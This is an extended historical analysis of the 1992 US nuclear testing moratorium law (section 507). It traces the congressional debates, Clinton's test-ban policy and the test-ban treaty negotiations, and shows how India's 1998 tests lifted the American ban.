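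Supporters answered that the military could prevent most such accidents by handling its weapons differently. Hatfield said bombers no longer stood on alert with nuclear weapons aboard. Pell noted that the Navy now attached warheads to Trident missiles only after loading the missiles into submarines. Edward Kennedy suspected that the administration had turned to safety only because the end of the Cold War had removed its other arguments. He compared the new argument to adding a few miles to a marathon when the runners were in the final stretch.

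Neither side disputed that some warheads could be safer. They disagreed over how much risk remained after the military changed its procedures, and whether reducing it justified the diplomatic harm of more tests. The sponsors took the problem seriously enough to allow 15 tests, though some of their allies thought this conceded too much. Pell was uncomfortable with the number, and Dodd hoped Congress would use its power of disapproval to block safety tests it found unnecessary.

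### Could scientists trust their calculations?

The opponents also argued that without tests nobody would know whether the remaining weapons worked. Reid went through the results of the 14 tests in fiscal years 1991 and 1992. One device released about a tenth of the energy its designers expected. In two others, the primary (the first stage of the weapon) gave half the predicted yield, and a fourth device fell about 16 percent short. Reid concluded that all the predictions had been wrong, though he gave figures for only four.

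Reid then cited the W52, a warhead that scientists had altered during the 1958–61 moratorium and that later proved to be a dud. He used it to show that designers who cannot test begin to believe their own calculations, but it shows this only for altered designs. The laboratory had replaced the W52's high explosive, and the 1992 safety programme proposed to do the same in other warheads. The W52 was therefore a good reason to test a warhead after giving it a new explosive, which the amendment allowed until 1996, but a weaker reason to keep testing unaltered warheads. Reid also described the W52 as a safety problem, although its fault was that it would not explode.

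Bryan said that since 1958 the United States had deployed 41 types of nuclear weapon, and that 14 of them had later needed corrections that involved nuclear tests. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, replied by citing a 1987 review by Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist whose estimates the sponsors relied on. Kidder had studied 14 such cases and found that they had "little, if any, relevance" to keeping the existing stockpile reliable. Pell explained that faults tend to appear in the first years after a weapon enters service. With no new designs coming, the arsenal would consist of older weapons already past that period.

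That answer works better for design faults than for ageing. Reid's other example, the Polaris warhead, had corroded in service. The amendment provided for such surprises by allowing one reliability test in each reporting period, but only until September 1996.

### Fifteen tests or forty

The amendment allowed 15 tests, of which nine might be left for safety testing. Domenici and Johnston said the country needed about 40. They relied on a list, which Johnston attributed to the Department of Energy, of seven warhead types that would stay in the stockpile and lacked at least one of the three modern safety features.

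| Warhead | Insensitive high explosive | Fire-resistant pit | Enhanced detonation safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-61 | missing | missing | |
| W-62 | missing | missing | missing |
| W-69 | missing | missing | missing |
| W-76 | missing | missing | |
| W-78 | missing | missing | |
| W-80 | | missing | |
| W-88 | missing | missing | |

According to the list, the laboratories normally needed at least five tests to certify a warhead, and all the changes together would take "at least forty tests, unless we cut corners". Five tests for each of seven warheads make 35. Domenici reached 40 by counting eight warheads, and Johnston assumed six or more tests for each warhead, which would make at least 42 for seven. These differences are small, and all of these rough estimates depend on the assumption that the laboratories would rebuild every warhead on the list.

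Kidder proposed to replace unsafe warheads with safer ones that already existed or were nearly ready. Pell read his plan, which dealt with three missile warheads, into the Congressional Record:

- The W-78 could give way to the W-87, a warhead from the MX missile, without any nuclear tests.
- The W-88, one of the two Trident warheads, could give way to the W-89, which the laboratories had developed for a cancelled bomber missile called SRAM II. Fitting it to the Trident would take no more than four tests.
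- The W-76, the other Trident warhead, could give way to a smaller number of the same modified W-89s, with no further tests.

The plan did not cover the B-61 bomb or the W-80 cruise missile warhead, and Pell acknowledged that bombs and cruise missiles still lacked fire-resistant pits. Cohen had already suggested the W-89 as a replacement for the W-69, the warhead of the SRAM-A, but said this would also need tests. Some of the nine safety tests would have been available for these weapons once the Trident work was done.

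The sponsors had the stronger argument. The opponents' figure of 40 was the number of tests needed for a programme that the administration had never ordered. Pell said the administration had decided against rebuilding these weapons because of the expense and because it thought their safety acceptable. The opponents therefore could not easily argue that 15 tests were too few.

### Expertise and presidential power

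Bryan warned that a testing programme could not simply be stopped and restarted, because skilled people would look for other jobs during the nine-month halt and the country would lose them for good. Hatfield asked where they would go, since Russia and France had stopped testing as well. He thought they could spend the time planning tests and working on safety projects that needed no nuclear explosion. His reply is more persuasive for physicists with few other employers than for the technicians Bryan had mentioned, who could find ordinary work elsewhere.

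Brent Scowcroft objected that the amendment would let Congress disapprove the whole test programme or a single test, "seriously interfering with the President's powers as Commander-in-Chief". Bob Dole, the Republican leader, added that no senator had the constitutional responsibility for the safety of nuclear weapons. Neither claimed Congress lacked the power to refuse money for tests. Scowcroft also listed things the administration wanted to learn that had little to do with accidents, such as whether sensors in space would survive a nuclear explosion and how to destroy a captured warhead of unknown design. He counted six tests scheduled up to July 1993, while the White House had told Johnston of only three safety tests in roughly the same period.

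### Sixty-eight votes for an unfinished text

The Senate adopted the amendment 68 to 26 on the evening of 3 August. Fifty-one Democrats and 17 Republicans voted for it, and three Democrats and 23 Republicans voted against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Mitchell said the Senate had never before voted for any limit on nuclear testing.

Not everyone who voted for the amendment fully supported its wording. Shortly before the vote, Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, announced that he would vote yes but wanted several changes. He thought the nine-month halt would use up time needed for safety tests before the 1996 cutoff. He also wanted the number of tests reconsidered, and reliability tests to include tests of how satellites and other equipment withstand a nuclear explosion. He asked for the ban to end if Russia resumed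 testing, or if China had not agreed to a moratorium by 1998.

Nunn's request about China went further than anything in the draft. Under Hatfield's wording, the American ban would end only if another country set off an explosion. Nunn would have ended it if China failed to make a promise by a certain date, even if China had not tested since the cutoff.

Johnston had spent the afternoon criticising the amendment, but he urged all senators to vote for it, expecting to revise it in conference, where a committee from the House and Senate settles the two chambers' differences over a bill. Cohen and Nunn planned to return to the subject in the defence authorisation bill, which they expected the following week. Some of the 68 votes for the amendment were therefore votes to keep negotiating. Congress nevertheless kept the nine-month halt, the 1996 date and the limit of 15 tests.

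### From "Russia" to "a foreign state"

Between 3 August and the final votes in late September, someone replaced "Russia" with "a foreign state". There were at least two opportunities to make the change. House and Senate negotiators worked on the energy and water bill during that time. The Senate also voted on 18 September on another Hatfield amendment about a testing moratorium, according to the Congressional Record's *Votes in Senate*. This amendment was to the defence authorisation bill, where Cohen and Nunn had wanted to make their changes. It remains uncertain who proposed the new wording, when, and for what stated reason.

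News reports from the time do not settle the matter, because they often got the condition wrong. The Los Angeles Times wrote in August that a test by "Russia or any other country" would lift the ban, but the Senate's text named only Russia. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* (1992) said the same text referred to the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association of former Soviet republics. After the House's final vote, the Los Angeles Times' *The House* still said the ban depended on the former Soviet republics, although the bill by then covered every country. Reporters seem to have focused on the moratorium and the cutoff date, and few readers can have learned what would end the ban.

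The August debate suggests why Congress might have wanted broader wording. Cohen had asked for a condition that covered "another country". Nunn was worried about China, which had set off a very large device that spring and was the only country still testing besides the United States and Britain. Watkins had complained that the cutoff ignored what other countries did. A condition limited to Russia would have kept the United States bound while China tested freely, and the broader wording dealt with that problem.

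The new wording also went further than either senator had asked. Cohen would have counted a test by any country, but only if the President found that it did harm. Nunn would have added only one country. The enacted text covered a test by any country and required no finding of harm.

| Text | American restraint | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopetski amendment, House, 4 June | One-year halt | A test by a former Soviet republic | The President, by certification |
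| S. 2064, Senate bill | One-year halt | A Russian test | Not specified in Dodd's summary |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | Ban on using the year's funds | A need for a safety test | The President, by certification |
| Hatfield's first draft, 3 August | Ban after 30 September 1996 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hatfield's revised draft, 3 August | The same | A Russian test | Nobody named |
| Cohen's proposal, 3 August | The same | A harmful test by any country, or a need to test a safety feature | The President, by certification |
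| Nunn's proposal, 3 August | The same | A Russian test, or no Chinese moratorium by 1998 | Not specified |
| Enacted law, 2 October | The same | A test by any foreign state | Nobody named |

The sponsors did not restore the certification that the House had wanted in June. They may have distrusted the Bush administration with certifications, though they did not give this reason in the August debate. Mitchell had ridiculed the committee's text because it let Bush end the moratorium by issuing a certification, and Cohen's version would have given a President similar room to judge whether a test did harm. A condition that depended only on an event left less to presidential discretion.

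### Why Bush signed

On 3 August the administration seemed ready to block the moratorium. The White House had already said that Bush would veto a bill that included it. Scowcroft wrote that he, Cheney and Watkins would all recommend a veto, and Cheney repeated this in a handwritten postscript to his own letter.

The superconducting super collider made the bill harder to veto, because the Senate had put the collider's funding and the limits on nuclear tests in the same bill. The House had voted against the project, so its supporters needed the Senate to save it. Just before the testing vote on 3 August, the Senate voted 62 to 32 against an attempt by Dale Bumpers of Arkansas to cut off the collider's funding, about $550 million for the coming year. The official estimate for the whole project had risen to more than $8 billion, of which Texas had promised $1 billion. Johnston told the Senate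 that it was "virtually now or never", because the scientists would not come back if Congress sent them home.

In late September the House accepted the testing provision by 224 to 151, and the Senate passed the bill by voice vote the same day. Bush could still have vetoed it and asked Congress for another bill without section 507, but the election was weeks away, and he could not be sure that the collider would survive another vote in the House. The claim that the collider ruled out a veto comes from one anonymous Republican in the Los Angeles Times, who named it as only part of the reason. Bush's opponent, Bill Clinton, supported a similar plan of limited tests followed by a complete stop, so a veto would also have drawn attention to an issue on which most voters seemed to agree with Clinton.

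The collider explains the decision better than fear of defeat in Congress, because the House majority was too small to override a veto.

When he signed the bill on 2 October, Bush (1992) first welcomed the money for the collider, which he said would help to maintain American leadership in high-energy physics. In the same statement, he complained that section 507 made American tests depend on another country's actions. Watkins had made almost the opposite complaint in August, about a draft that took no account of other countries. The two complaints are compatible because the administration wanted to go on testing whatever other countries did. Hatfield's exception, which had answered Cohen's objection to the ban, therefore could not have answered Bush's.

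## How did the law shape American policy and the test-ban talks from 1993 to 1996?

Bush left office in January 1993 without the new legislation he had promised, and Bill Clinton took over with more than five months of the nine-month halt left. After 1 July 1993 Clinton could send Congress a report, wait 90 days and begin using the quota of 15 tests. If he sent no report, the United States would not test. His campaign position did not settle the choice, because he had supported some tests followed by a complete ban.

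### The plan to use the quota

Clinton's advisers at first drafted a plan to resume American tests by late 1993 and seek a worldwide treaty that still allowed explosions below one kiloton, according to Daryl Kimball's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* (2024). (Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for a test ban.) The Washington Post revealed the plan on 30 April 1993, and congressional leaders were furious. They said that Congress had wanted a comprehensive ban, and a treaty that allowed small explosions would not be one.

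They also turned against the tests that section 507 allowed. Clinton's administration had planned nine, according to *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The administration had hoped to satisfy members who opposed indefinite testing, but the plan hardened their opposition to any tests. The sponsors' allies objected to even nine tests less than a year after the sponsors had defended a quota of 15 as enough for the necessary safety work.

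The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more nuclear tests. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, the President's science adviser John Gibbons, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Clinton that the arsenal would stay safe and reliable without them. O'Leary's view was especially influential because her department ran both the laboratories and the Nevada test site. Her predecessor, James Watkins, had recommended vetoing the moratorium.

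Section 507 gave O'Leary and her allies an advantage because they only had to persuade Clinton not to send Congress a report. Officials who wanted tests had to persuade him to send one that included a plan for ending all tests by 1996, and then defend it for 90 days against the people who had just attacked the draft.

### "As long as no other nation tests"

In *The President's Radio Address* of 3 July, Clinton (1993) announced that he would extend the halt at least until the end of September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". He accepted that more tests could improve safety and reliability somewhat and help the country prepare for a permanent ban. But he thought they would also undercut American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons and ensure that other countries resumed testing, and that these harms outweighed the benefits.

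He also said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order the Department of Energy to prepare for more tests while he asked Congress to approve them. In the meantime, the department had to keep the ability to test.

The White House's *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993), a background paper issued the same day, called this a "no first test" policy. Any extension beyond September 1994 would depend partly on progress toward a treaty and whether the other nuclear powers showed "reciprocal restraint". The United States gave other governments its condition in writing on 20 July, when it sent the text of Clinton's address to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that would negotiate the treaty (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 93/07/20 from the representative of the United States of America*, 1993).

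Clinton had in effect adopted a reciprocity condition three years before the one in subsection (f) would apply, but his was looser. Under subsection (f), a foreign test would immediately lift a legal ban. In July 1993, the nine-month halt had just expired and no outright ban was in force, so a foreign test would only start preparations, which Clinton could stop at any time. He also promised to seek approval from Congress, although section 507 allowed tests unless Congress blocked them.

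### China tests first

The condition held for three months, until China exploded a device underground at Lop Nur, its test site in the northwest, on 5 October 1993. More than 20 countries had urged it not to test, but China had never joined the moratorium. According to Medalia, China replied to critics that it had conducted 39 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States, and that it needed a few more for safety and reliability. It also reportedly wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it would stop testing once a comprehensive treaty took effect.

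Clinton did what he had said he would do, up to a point. The same day he directed the Department of Energy to put the country in a position to test in 1994, provided that the administration met the reporting and review conditions of section 507 that spring. The Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993) lists what he would consider before ordering a test:

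- how much more tests would improve the safety and reliability of the arsenal before a treaty
- how far China and others had responded to the appeal for a global moratorium
- progress in the treaty negotiations
- what American tests would do to wider efforts against proliferation

Only the second item concerned reciprocity, and it covered the conduct of all the nuclear powers. Russia and France were still refraining from tests, and both had tied their restraint to that of the United States. An American test in response to China's would have given them a reason to resume. It would have done little harm to China, which wanted to finish its own test series. The first item gave no reason to test either, because Clinton had already found the arsenal safe and reliable.

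Clinton extended the halt again in 1994. Medalia lists further Chinese tests that year, on 10 June and 7 October. On 30 January 1995 the administration announced that the halt would continue until a comprehensive test-ban treaty entered into force, on the assumption that countries would sign one by 30 September 1996. Exon told the Senate in August 1995 that the administration had never sought authority for a test.

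The threat had some substance, because the United States could still have tested. When Kimball visited the Nevada site in September 1994, a 152-foot tower still stood over the shaft for Icecap, a test that the Los Alamos laboratory and Britain had planned for 1993. Trailers full of measuring equipment surrounded the tower, and the control centre was quiet but in working order. However, the United States had decided that a Chinese test was not a good enough reason to test.

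### A substitute for testing

The laboratories had lost the argument in July 1993, but Clinton still needed their support. Their directors vouched for the warheads, and senators would listen if the directors testified that a test ban was dangerous. In his radio address, Clinton promised to keep confidence in the arsenal by other means. He directed the Department of Energy to start what became the stockpile stewardship programme, a plan to maintain warheads through inspection, computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions.

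The programme gave weapons scientists expensive new machines and new problems to work on. In the Senate in 1995, Richard Bryan of Nevada named three of them: the National Ignition Facility, which would use lasers to produce small fusion reactions; Atlas, which would compress materials with huge electrical pulses; and DARHT, which would take X-ray pictures of mock warheads as they imploded. Bryan doubted that all of the machines together could replace nuclear tests.

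Dirk Kempthorne, an Idaho Republican, raised the same doubt more precisely in that debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996* (1995). He said the programme would take about ten years to build and perhaps another ten to prove accurate. American warheads had a design life of roughly 20 years, and many would reach it around 2000, so the country would depend for some time on old weapons and an unproven way of checking them.

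JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, gave a partial answer that August. Sidney Drell, who had led the 1990 panel on warhead safety, chaired the study. The group reported high confidence in the weapons that would stay in service, based on more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years. It recommended widening the gap between the energy a warhead's first stage was sure to produce and the minimum needed to set off the second. One simple way was to adjust the tritium-bearing gas inside the weapon or refill it more often. JASON also warned designers against "improvements", which might introduce new faults.

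Bruce Tarter, the director of the Livermore laboratory, said stewardship needed at least $4 billion a year, and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, complained in 1996 that Clinton had asked for only $3.7 billion. The money seems to have won support. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, had argued against the moratorium in 1992. In 1995 he helped write an amendment that added $239 million for stewardship, and in 1996 he voted against loosening section 507. Both senators from Nevada, home of the test site, voted to loosen it.

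### Four pounds or 500 tons

Once Clinton had decided to seek a treaty, his government had to settle what the treaty would ban. Until August 1995, American negotiators wanted to prohibit every nuclear explosion except hydronuclear experiments with a yield of up to four pounds of TNT. In these experiments, scientists surround plutonium or uranium with high explosive, much as in a weapon, but change the amount or arrangement of the material so that it releases very little nuclear energy.

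Other governments wanted higher limits. Bryan cited press reports that Britain favoured 100 pounds, Russia 10 tons, and France 100 to 200 tons. The Pentagon wanted the right to test at up to 500 tons if a serious fault appeared in an important warhead.

In the summer of 1995 the Senate Armed Services Committee added $50 million to the annual defence bill to prepare for hydronuclear experiments, money that the administration had not requested. Exon and Hatfield proposed an amendment to remove it. When the Senate debated the amendment on 4 August, Reid argued that the four-pound limit showed the dispute was absurd. He said that his father had been a miner and that four pounds of dynamite was not very much, and he offered to write the limit into the bill. Exon was suspicious because the same bill ordered a study of experiments with yields of up to 20 tons. Kempthorne replied that it was only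 a study.

The senators disagreed about whether section 507 covered these experiments. Exon said that the committee's plan violated the section, because the President could conduct only tests that he had listed in a report to Congress. Reid said that the experiments were not nuclear tests and fell well outside the law's scope. Both readings were possible because Congress had never defined a nuclear test.

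John Glenn of Ohio pointed out that a 1994 law required the United States to punish any country without nuclear weapons that exploded a device with a nuclear yield of just one pound. He noted that the committee now wanted Americans to conduct experiments four times as large. Kyl, who supported the experiments, reminded Edward Kennedy that in 1992 Kennedy had thought a treaty need not forbid safety tests of a few pounds. Kennedy replied that many countries had since made it clear they would not accept a treaty that allowed such tests, and that the treaty was too important to lose.

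Both sides claimed the support of JASON. In November 1994 the group had opposed hydronuclear tests on balance, partly because they would be more useful to a country developing its first weapons than to the United States. Reid and Kyl quoted its newer report, which praised experiments with high explosive and nuclear material. But that passage was about experiments that never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction, as Exon and Carl Levin pointed out. On hydronuclear tests the new report was as sceptical as the old one. Exon had its full summary printed in the Congressional Record:

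| Nuclear yield | What an experiment could show | JASON's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining reaction | How weapon materials behave under realistic conditions | Useful, and a treaty should allow it |
| Below 4 pounds | Whether an accidental detonation would produce a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process | Incomplete and possibly misleading |
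| About 500 tons | Whether the gas that boosts the explosion ignites and starts to burn | Some value, but only if the tests never stop |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether the repair of a very serious fault has worked | An emergency measure that would mean leaving the treaty |

The finding on 500-ton tests weakened the Pentagon's case the most. Such a test can show that a rebuilt warhead still works, but laboratories would go on rebuilding warheads for decades. Allowing the tests for only a few years would not cover weapons rebuilt later, and allowing them permanently would mean the treaty was no longer a comprehensive ban.

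Reid and Bryan both acknowledged that, even with the committee's $50 million, no experiment could take place without the President's consent. One week after the debate, Clinton ruled the experiments out.

### Zero yield

On 11 August 1995, Clinton's *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) committed the United States to a treaty that would prohibit any nuclear explosion, however small. Robert Bell, his adviser on defence policy, explained the reasoning to reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that nobody would need to test once stewardship was fully running, in about ten years, but the Pentagon worried about the years before then. If inspectors found a fault so basic that the laboratories had to redesign a crucial warhead, a test with a yield of about 500 tons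 might be the only way to check the new version.

Bell did not dispute this. But the Conference on Disarmament worked by consensus, so any one country could block a treaty, and the administration thought there was very little chance that all of them would accept a 500-ton limit. Clinton relied instead on a clause that would let a country withdraw from the treaty to protect its supreme national interests. He would be prepared to withdraw and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, after hearing from the laboratory directors and the military commander of the nuclear forces, could no longer certify a critical type of weapon. He also set up an annual certification of the whole stockpile. These procedures gave the laboratory directors a formal part in any decision to resume testing.

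Section 507 also weakened the 500-ton option, although Bell did not mention this. Even if negotiators had won the right to conduct 500-ton tests, the United States could not have conducted them after September 1996 unless another country tested or Congress passed a new law.

Bell called the decision a unanimous recommendation from the national security agencies and denied that Clinton had overruled anyone. The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Pentagon had asked for a 500-ton limit but accepted zero once Clinton attached the promise to withdraw in an emergency.

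Critics thought the promise worthless. *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued that nobody could maintain a reliable arsenal without tests and that Clinton had therefore committed the country to unilateral nuclear disarmament. The paper assumed that reliability required testing, a claim JASON had just examined and rejected.

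The timing depended a good deal on events abroad. According to Bell, the administration waited to learn whether the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would extend it and who would be the next president of France. In May 1995 the treaty's members made it permanent and agreed to complete a test ban no later than 1996. Many of them would have regarded an American demand to allow small tests as a breach of that bargain. On 10 August France endorsed a complete ban, one day before Clinton did.

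### Thirteen foreign tests, and none by Britain

France was also about to test again. On 13 June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, had announced eight explosions at Mururoa Atoll in the South Pacific. The armed forces reportedly wanted to check existing warheads, validate a new one, and gather data for computer simulations that would make further tests unnecessary. The United States offered to share its simulation technology, but Chirac called his decision irrevocable. France conducted six of the tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996, and Chirac ended the series two days later.

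China tested on 15 May 1995, days after the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference ended, and again on 17 August, less than a week after Clinton's zero-yield decision. It conducted its last two tests on 8 June and 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium on 30 July. Russia kept to its moratorium throughout.

Foreign states tested 13 times between Clinton's pledge of July 1993 and the end of September 1996, China seven times and France six. The United States did not test, and its quota expired unused. In a letter to Exon dated 31 July 1995 and printed in the Congressional Record, Defense Secretary William Perry wrote that the extended halt was subject to the same understandings as before. If those understandings included the condition that no other country test, the administration had stopped enforcing it.

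None of these explosions affected subsection (f), which counted only tests after 30 September 1996. China finished testing two months before that date. In January 1996 Jiang Zemin, China's president, had told Glenn and two other senators that China would complete its tests by the time a treaty took effect, if negotiators could finish one that year. China therefore seems to have timed its tests to the treaty, and there is no sign that it was trying to avoid triggering subsection (f).

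Britain had no test site of its own, so the law constrained it more directly than any other foreign nuclear power. Clinton could have let Britain use its share of the quota in Nevada, but his extension of the moratorium in July 1993 halted work on Icecap, and Britain never tested again after 1991. On the day of the zero-yield decision, Bell said that Washington would consult the British closely but that they "fall under this decision".

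### The deadline in Geneva

Section 507 required only a plan for achieving a test ban by 1996, although Clinton often said that Congress had directed the government to negotiate one by then. The administration adopted the date as its own goal and repeated it after China's test in October 1993. Formal negotiations began in Geneva early in 1994, and in May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to finish them by 1996. That promise made an American statutory date an international commitment as well.

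Supporters had hoped in 1992 that a test ban would be finished in time for the 1995 conference, but it was not. The United States could show that it had halted its own tests for more than two years and that negotiations were under way. Early in 1995 it also dropped its demand for a special right to leave the test-ban treaty after ten years, which had made other countries suspect that the nuclear powers did not mean to stop testing for good.

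After August 1995 the main dispute over the treaty's scope was with Russia, which had insisted on the right to conduct explosions of tens of tons. That October American officials prepared for talks between Lynn Davis of the State Department and Georgi Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister. The National Security Council's *Revised CTBT Package for Davis-Mamedov* (1995) paired a joint statement on the treaty with ground rules for scientific and technical cooperation. As with France, Washington seems to have used its stewardship work to make a complete ban easier to accept. Russia agreed to zero yield in April 1996.

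China was the last to give way. It had accepted a ban on weapons tests of any size but wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for purposes such as construction. Nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, so the exception would have ruined the treaty. China dropped the demand on 6 June 1996, two days before its next test.

By then the negotiators were short of time, because they aimed to finish by 28 June so that the UN General Assembly could take up the treaty in September. The draft had once contained more than 1,000 objections from individual governments, but the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, had replaced it with his own text. The negotiators still disagreed about inspections and about which countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect.

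### The Kyl–Reid amendment

Two days before that deadline, the Senate voted on whether to loosen section 507. Kyl and Reid had proposed letting the President conduct tests after 30 September 1996 until a comprehensive treaty took effect, provided he first sent Congress a report and Congress did not disapprove within 90 days.

In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996), Kyl argued against the reciprocity clause on the grounds that a French test gave the United States no reason to test. He said a country should test because its own weapons might be unsafe or unreliable, or to learn how to disable a terrorist's bomb, but that subsection (f) made no allowance for these needs and would let the President order tests after any foreign test without telling Congress.

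Kyl also found a gap in Clinton's policy. Clinton had said he might need to withdraw from the treaty to test a faulty warhead. But from October 1996 until the treaty entered into force, which might take years, American law would forbid the test and there would be no treaty in force to withdraw from. Kyl asked, "What if we do not have a CTBT for 10 years or 15 years?"

The National Security Council replied to Exon on the administration's behalf. Its letter did not deny the gap, but said that preparing a test in Nevada would take a year or more, leaving time to ask Congress for money and a change in the law. The administration objected mainly to the timing, because other governments might conclude that the United States planned a last round of tests after signing the treaty but before it entered into force, just as China, the only country still testing, was about to stop. O'Leary and John Holum,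 the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent similar warnings.

Kyl offered to postpone the vote until the Geneva deadline had passed, which met part of this objection. Levin also objected more broadly that the law of treaties bars a country that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose before it takes effect, and he thought the amendment prepared the way for doing so. He was stretching the rule, since the amendment would only have permitted testing. But he was right that the congressional check Kyl offered was weak, because the President could veto a resolution of disapproval.

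Exon rejected Kyl's claim that the law would bind the United States alone. He said its only effect was that the United States would not be the first to test after 30 September. That was a fair description of the reciprocity clause, but it did not answer Kyl's point about safety. The drafters had accepted the safety risk in 1992, when they left Cohen's safety exception out of the final text.

The Senate set the amendment aside by 53 votes to 45. Cohen and Johnston voted with Kyl, and Nunn voted against him, mainly because of the timing. The majority was much narrower than the 1992 majority for the moratorium, but section 507 remained unchanged.

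The negotiators missed their June deadline. India, which wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date, blocked agreement in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the date Congress had chosen four years earlier, and Clinton was the first leader to sign.

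### How much was the law's doing?

Participants gave the law a good deal of credit. O'Leary wrote in 1996 that the moratorium had contributed significantly to American efforts against proliferation. Kennedy went further and told the Senate that it had convinced the other four nuclear powers that a ban would serve their security. That is hard to believe of China, which tested seven times while the United States refrained, or of France, which broke its own halt after three years. The claim also doesn't fit Russia, which had inherited a moratorium older than the American one.

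A Washington Post editorial that Levin had reprinted in the Congressional Record argued that a test ban became possible only when the great powers' rivalry faded with the end of the Cold War. This explains why the nuclear powers needed new warheads less urgently, but not why the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Cold War was already over when Bush chose to continue with about six tests a year.

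The change of president does not explain why the halt continued. Clinton wanted a treaty, but his advisers first planned to resume testing in 1993 and seek a treaty that allowed small explosions. He changed course under pressure from members of Congress, who could point to a law they had just passed. Without section 507, he would have inherited an active programme with tests scheduled up to July 1993, and would have had to cancel them over the objections of the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories. He might have done so eventually, but in his first months it would have been harder than letting an existing halt continue, and Russia and France might have resumed testing before he acted.

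The case that the law shaped events is weaker after 1993. Kimball's account of how American testing ended gives Congress an important part, but it starts with protests in Kazakhstan against Soviet tests and ends with the advice of O'Leary and Gibbons. The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty influenced the zero-yield decision more than section 507 did. It gave more than 170 countries a promise they could hold the nuclear powers to, and those countries would not have accepted a test ban with exceptions. The zero-yield decision helped to finish the talks on time. The CTBTO's *20 years since Clinton announced a true zero-yield CTBT* (2015), published by the organisation that prepares for the test-ban treaty's entry into force, says that people at the time saw the decision as crucial to concluding the talks by 1996.

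The nine-month halt, the reporting rules that made it easier to extend the halt than to resume testing, and the 1996 end date for tests were the most influential parts of section 507. The reciprocity clause probably had the least influence in these years, since it took effect only on 1 October 1996. Clinton's own version of the clause had failed to stop China or France from testing. He ordered preparations after the first of their 13 tests, but never responded with an American test.

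## What happened when other states tested?

India met the condition in subsection (f) on 11 May 1998, when it set off nuclear explosions at Pokhran. The American ban, which had lasted just over 19 months, ended that day without any decision by President Clinton or Congress. The United States had still not resumed testing by the end of 2025. Congress has kept the lapsed ban in the statute book and moved it twice.

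### The explosions that counted

India announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Pakistan followed with five on 28 May and one on 30 May, according to Medalia's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban* (2006).

Experts doubted some of these numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* cites the seismologist Terry Wallace, who found evidence of only one explosion on 11 May. He put its yield at 10 to 15 kilotons, while India had claimed about 43 kilotons for its largest device. He found no trace of the 13 May tests. American intelligence officials thought Pakistan had probably tested two weapons on 28 May, not the five it claimed. The exact count did not matter legally, because India had plainly exploded a nuclear device on 11 May.

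The French and Chinese tests earlier in 1996 did not count because they came before the cutoff of 30 September.

Medalia notes that in May 2005 Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, warned that "action would have to be taken" if North Korea conducted a nuclear test. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but this did not change American law because the 1992 law's ban on U.S. testing was no longer in effect.

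| Date | State | Tests announced | Effect on the American ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1996 | France | 1 | None, because it came before the cutoff |
| 29 July 1996 | China | 1 | None, because it came before the cutoff |
| 11 and 13 May 1998 | India | 5 | Lifted on 11 May |
| 28 and 30 May 1998 | Pakistan | 6 | Already lifted |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea | 1 | Already lifted |
| 25 May 2009 | North Korea | 1 | Already lifted |
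| 12 February 2013 | North Korea | 1 | Already lifted |
| 6 January 2016 | North Korea | 1 | Already lifted |
| 9 September 2016 | North Korea | 1 | Already lifted |
| 3 September 2017 | North Korea | 1 | Already lifted |

### Washington in May 1998

India's tests triggered two American laws. The Glenn amendment, the 1994 law that punishes new nuclear states for testing, required the President to impose sanctions. Clinton announced them on 13 May and extended them to Pakistan on 30 May. The sanctions ended development aid and arms sales, cut off government credit and restricted American bank loans. Section 507 permitted but did not require Clinton to test, and he showed no public interest in doing so.

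A Senate subcommittee met on the afternoon of 13 May for a hearing it had planned a month earlier, when the subject was to be the booming relationship with India. None of the three senators' opening statements, printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Crisis in South Asia* (1998), mentioned that the American ban had just ended. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the full committee, came closest to mentioning this. He said the explosions showed how vital the American deterrent was, and he wanted a "careful, top-to-bottom review" of the country's nuclear infrastructure. But his immediate demands were for sanctions and a national missile defence.

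At the same hearing, an official read a statement in which Clinton urged India's neighbours not to follow its example: "It is not necessary to respond to this in kind." He mainly meant Pakistan, and he could hardly have made this appeal if the United States had been preparing its own test in Nevada.

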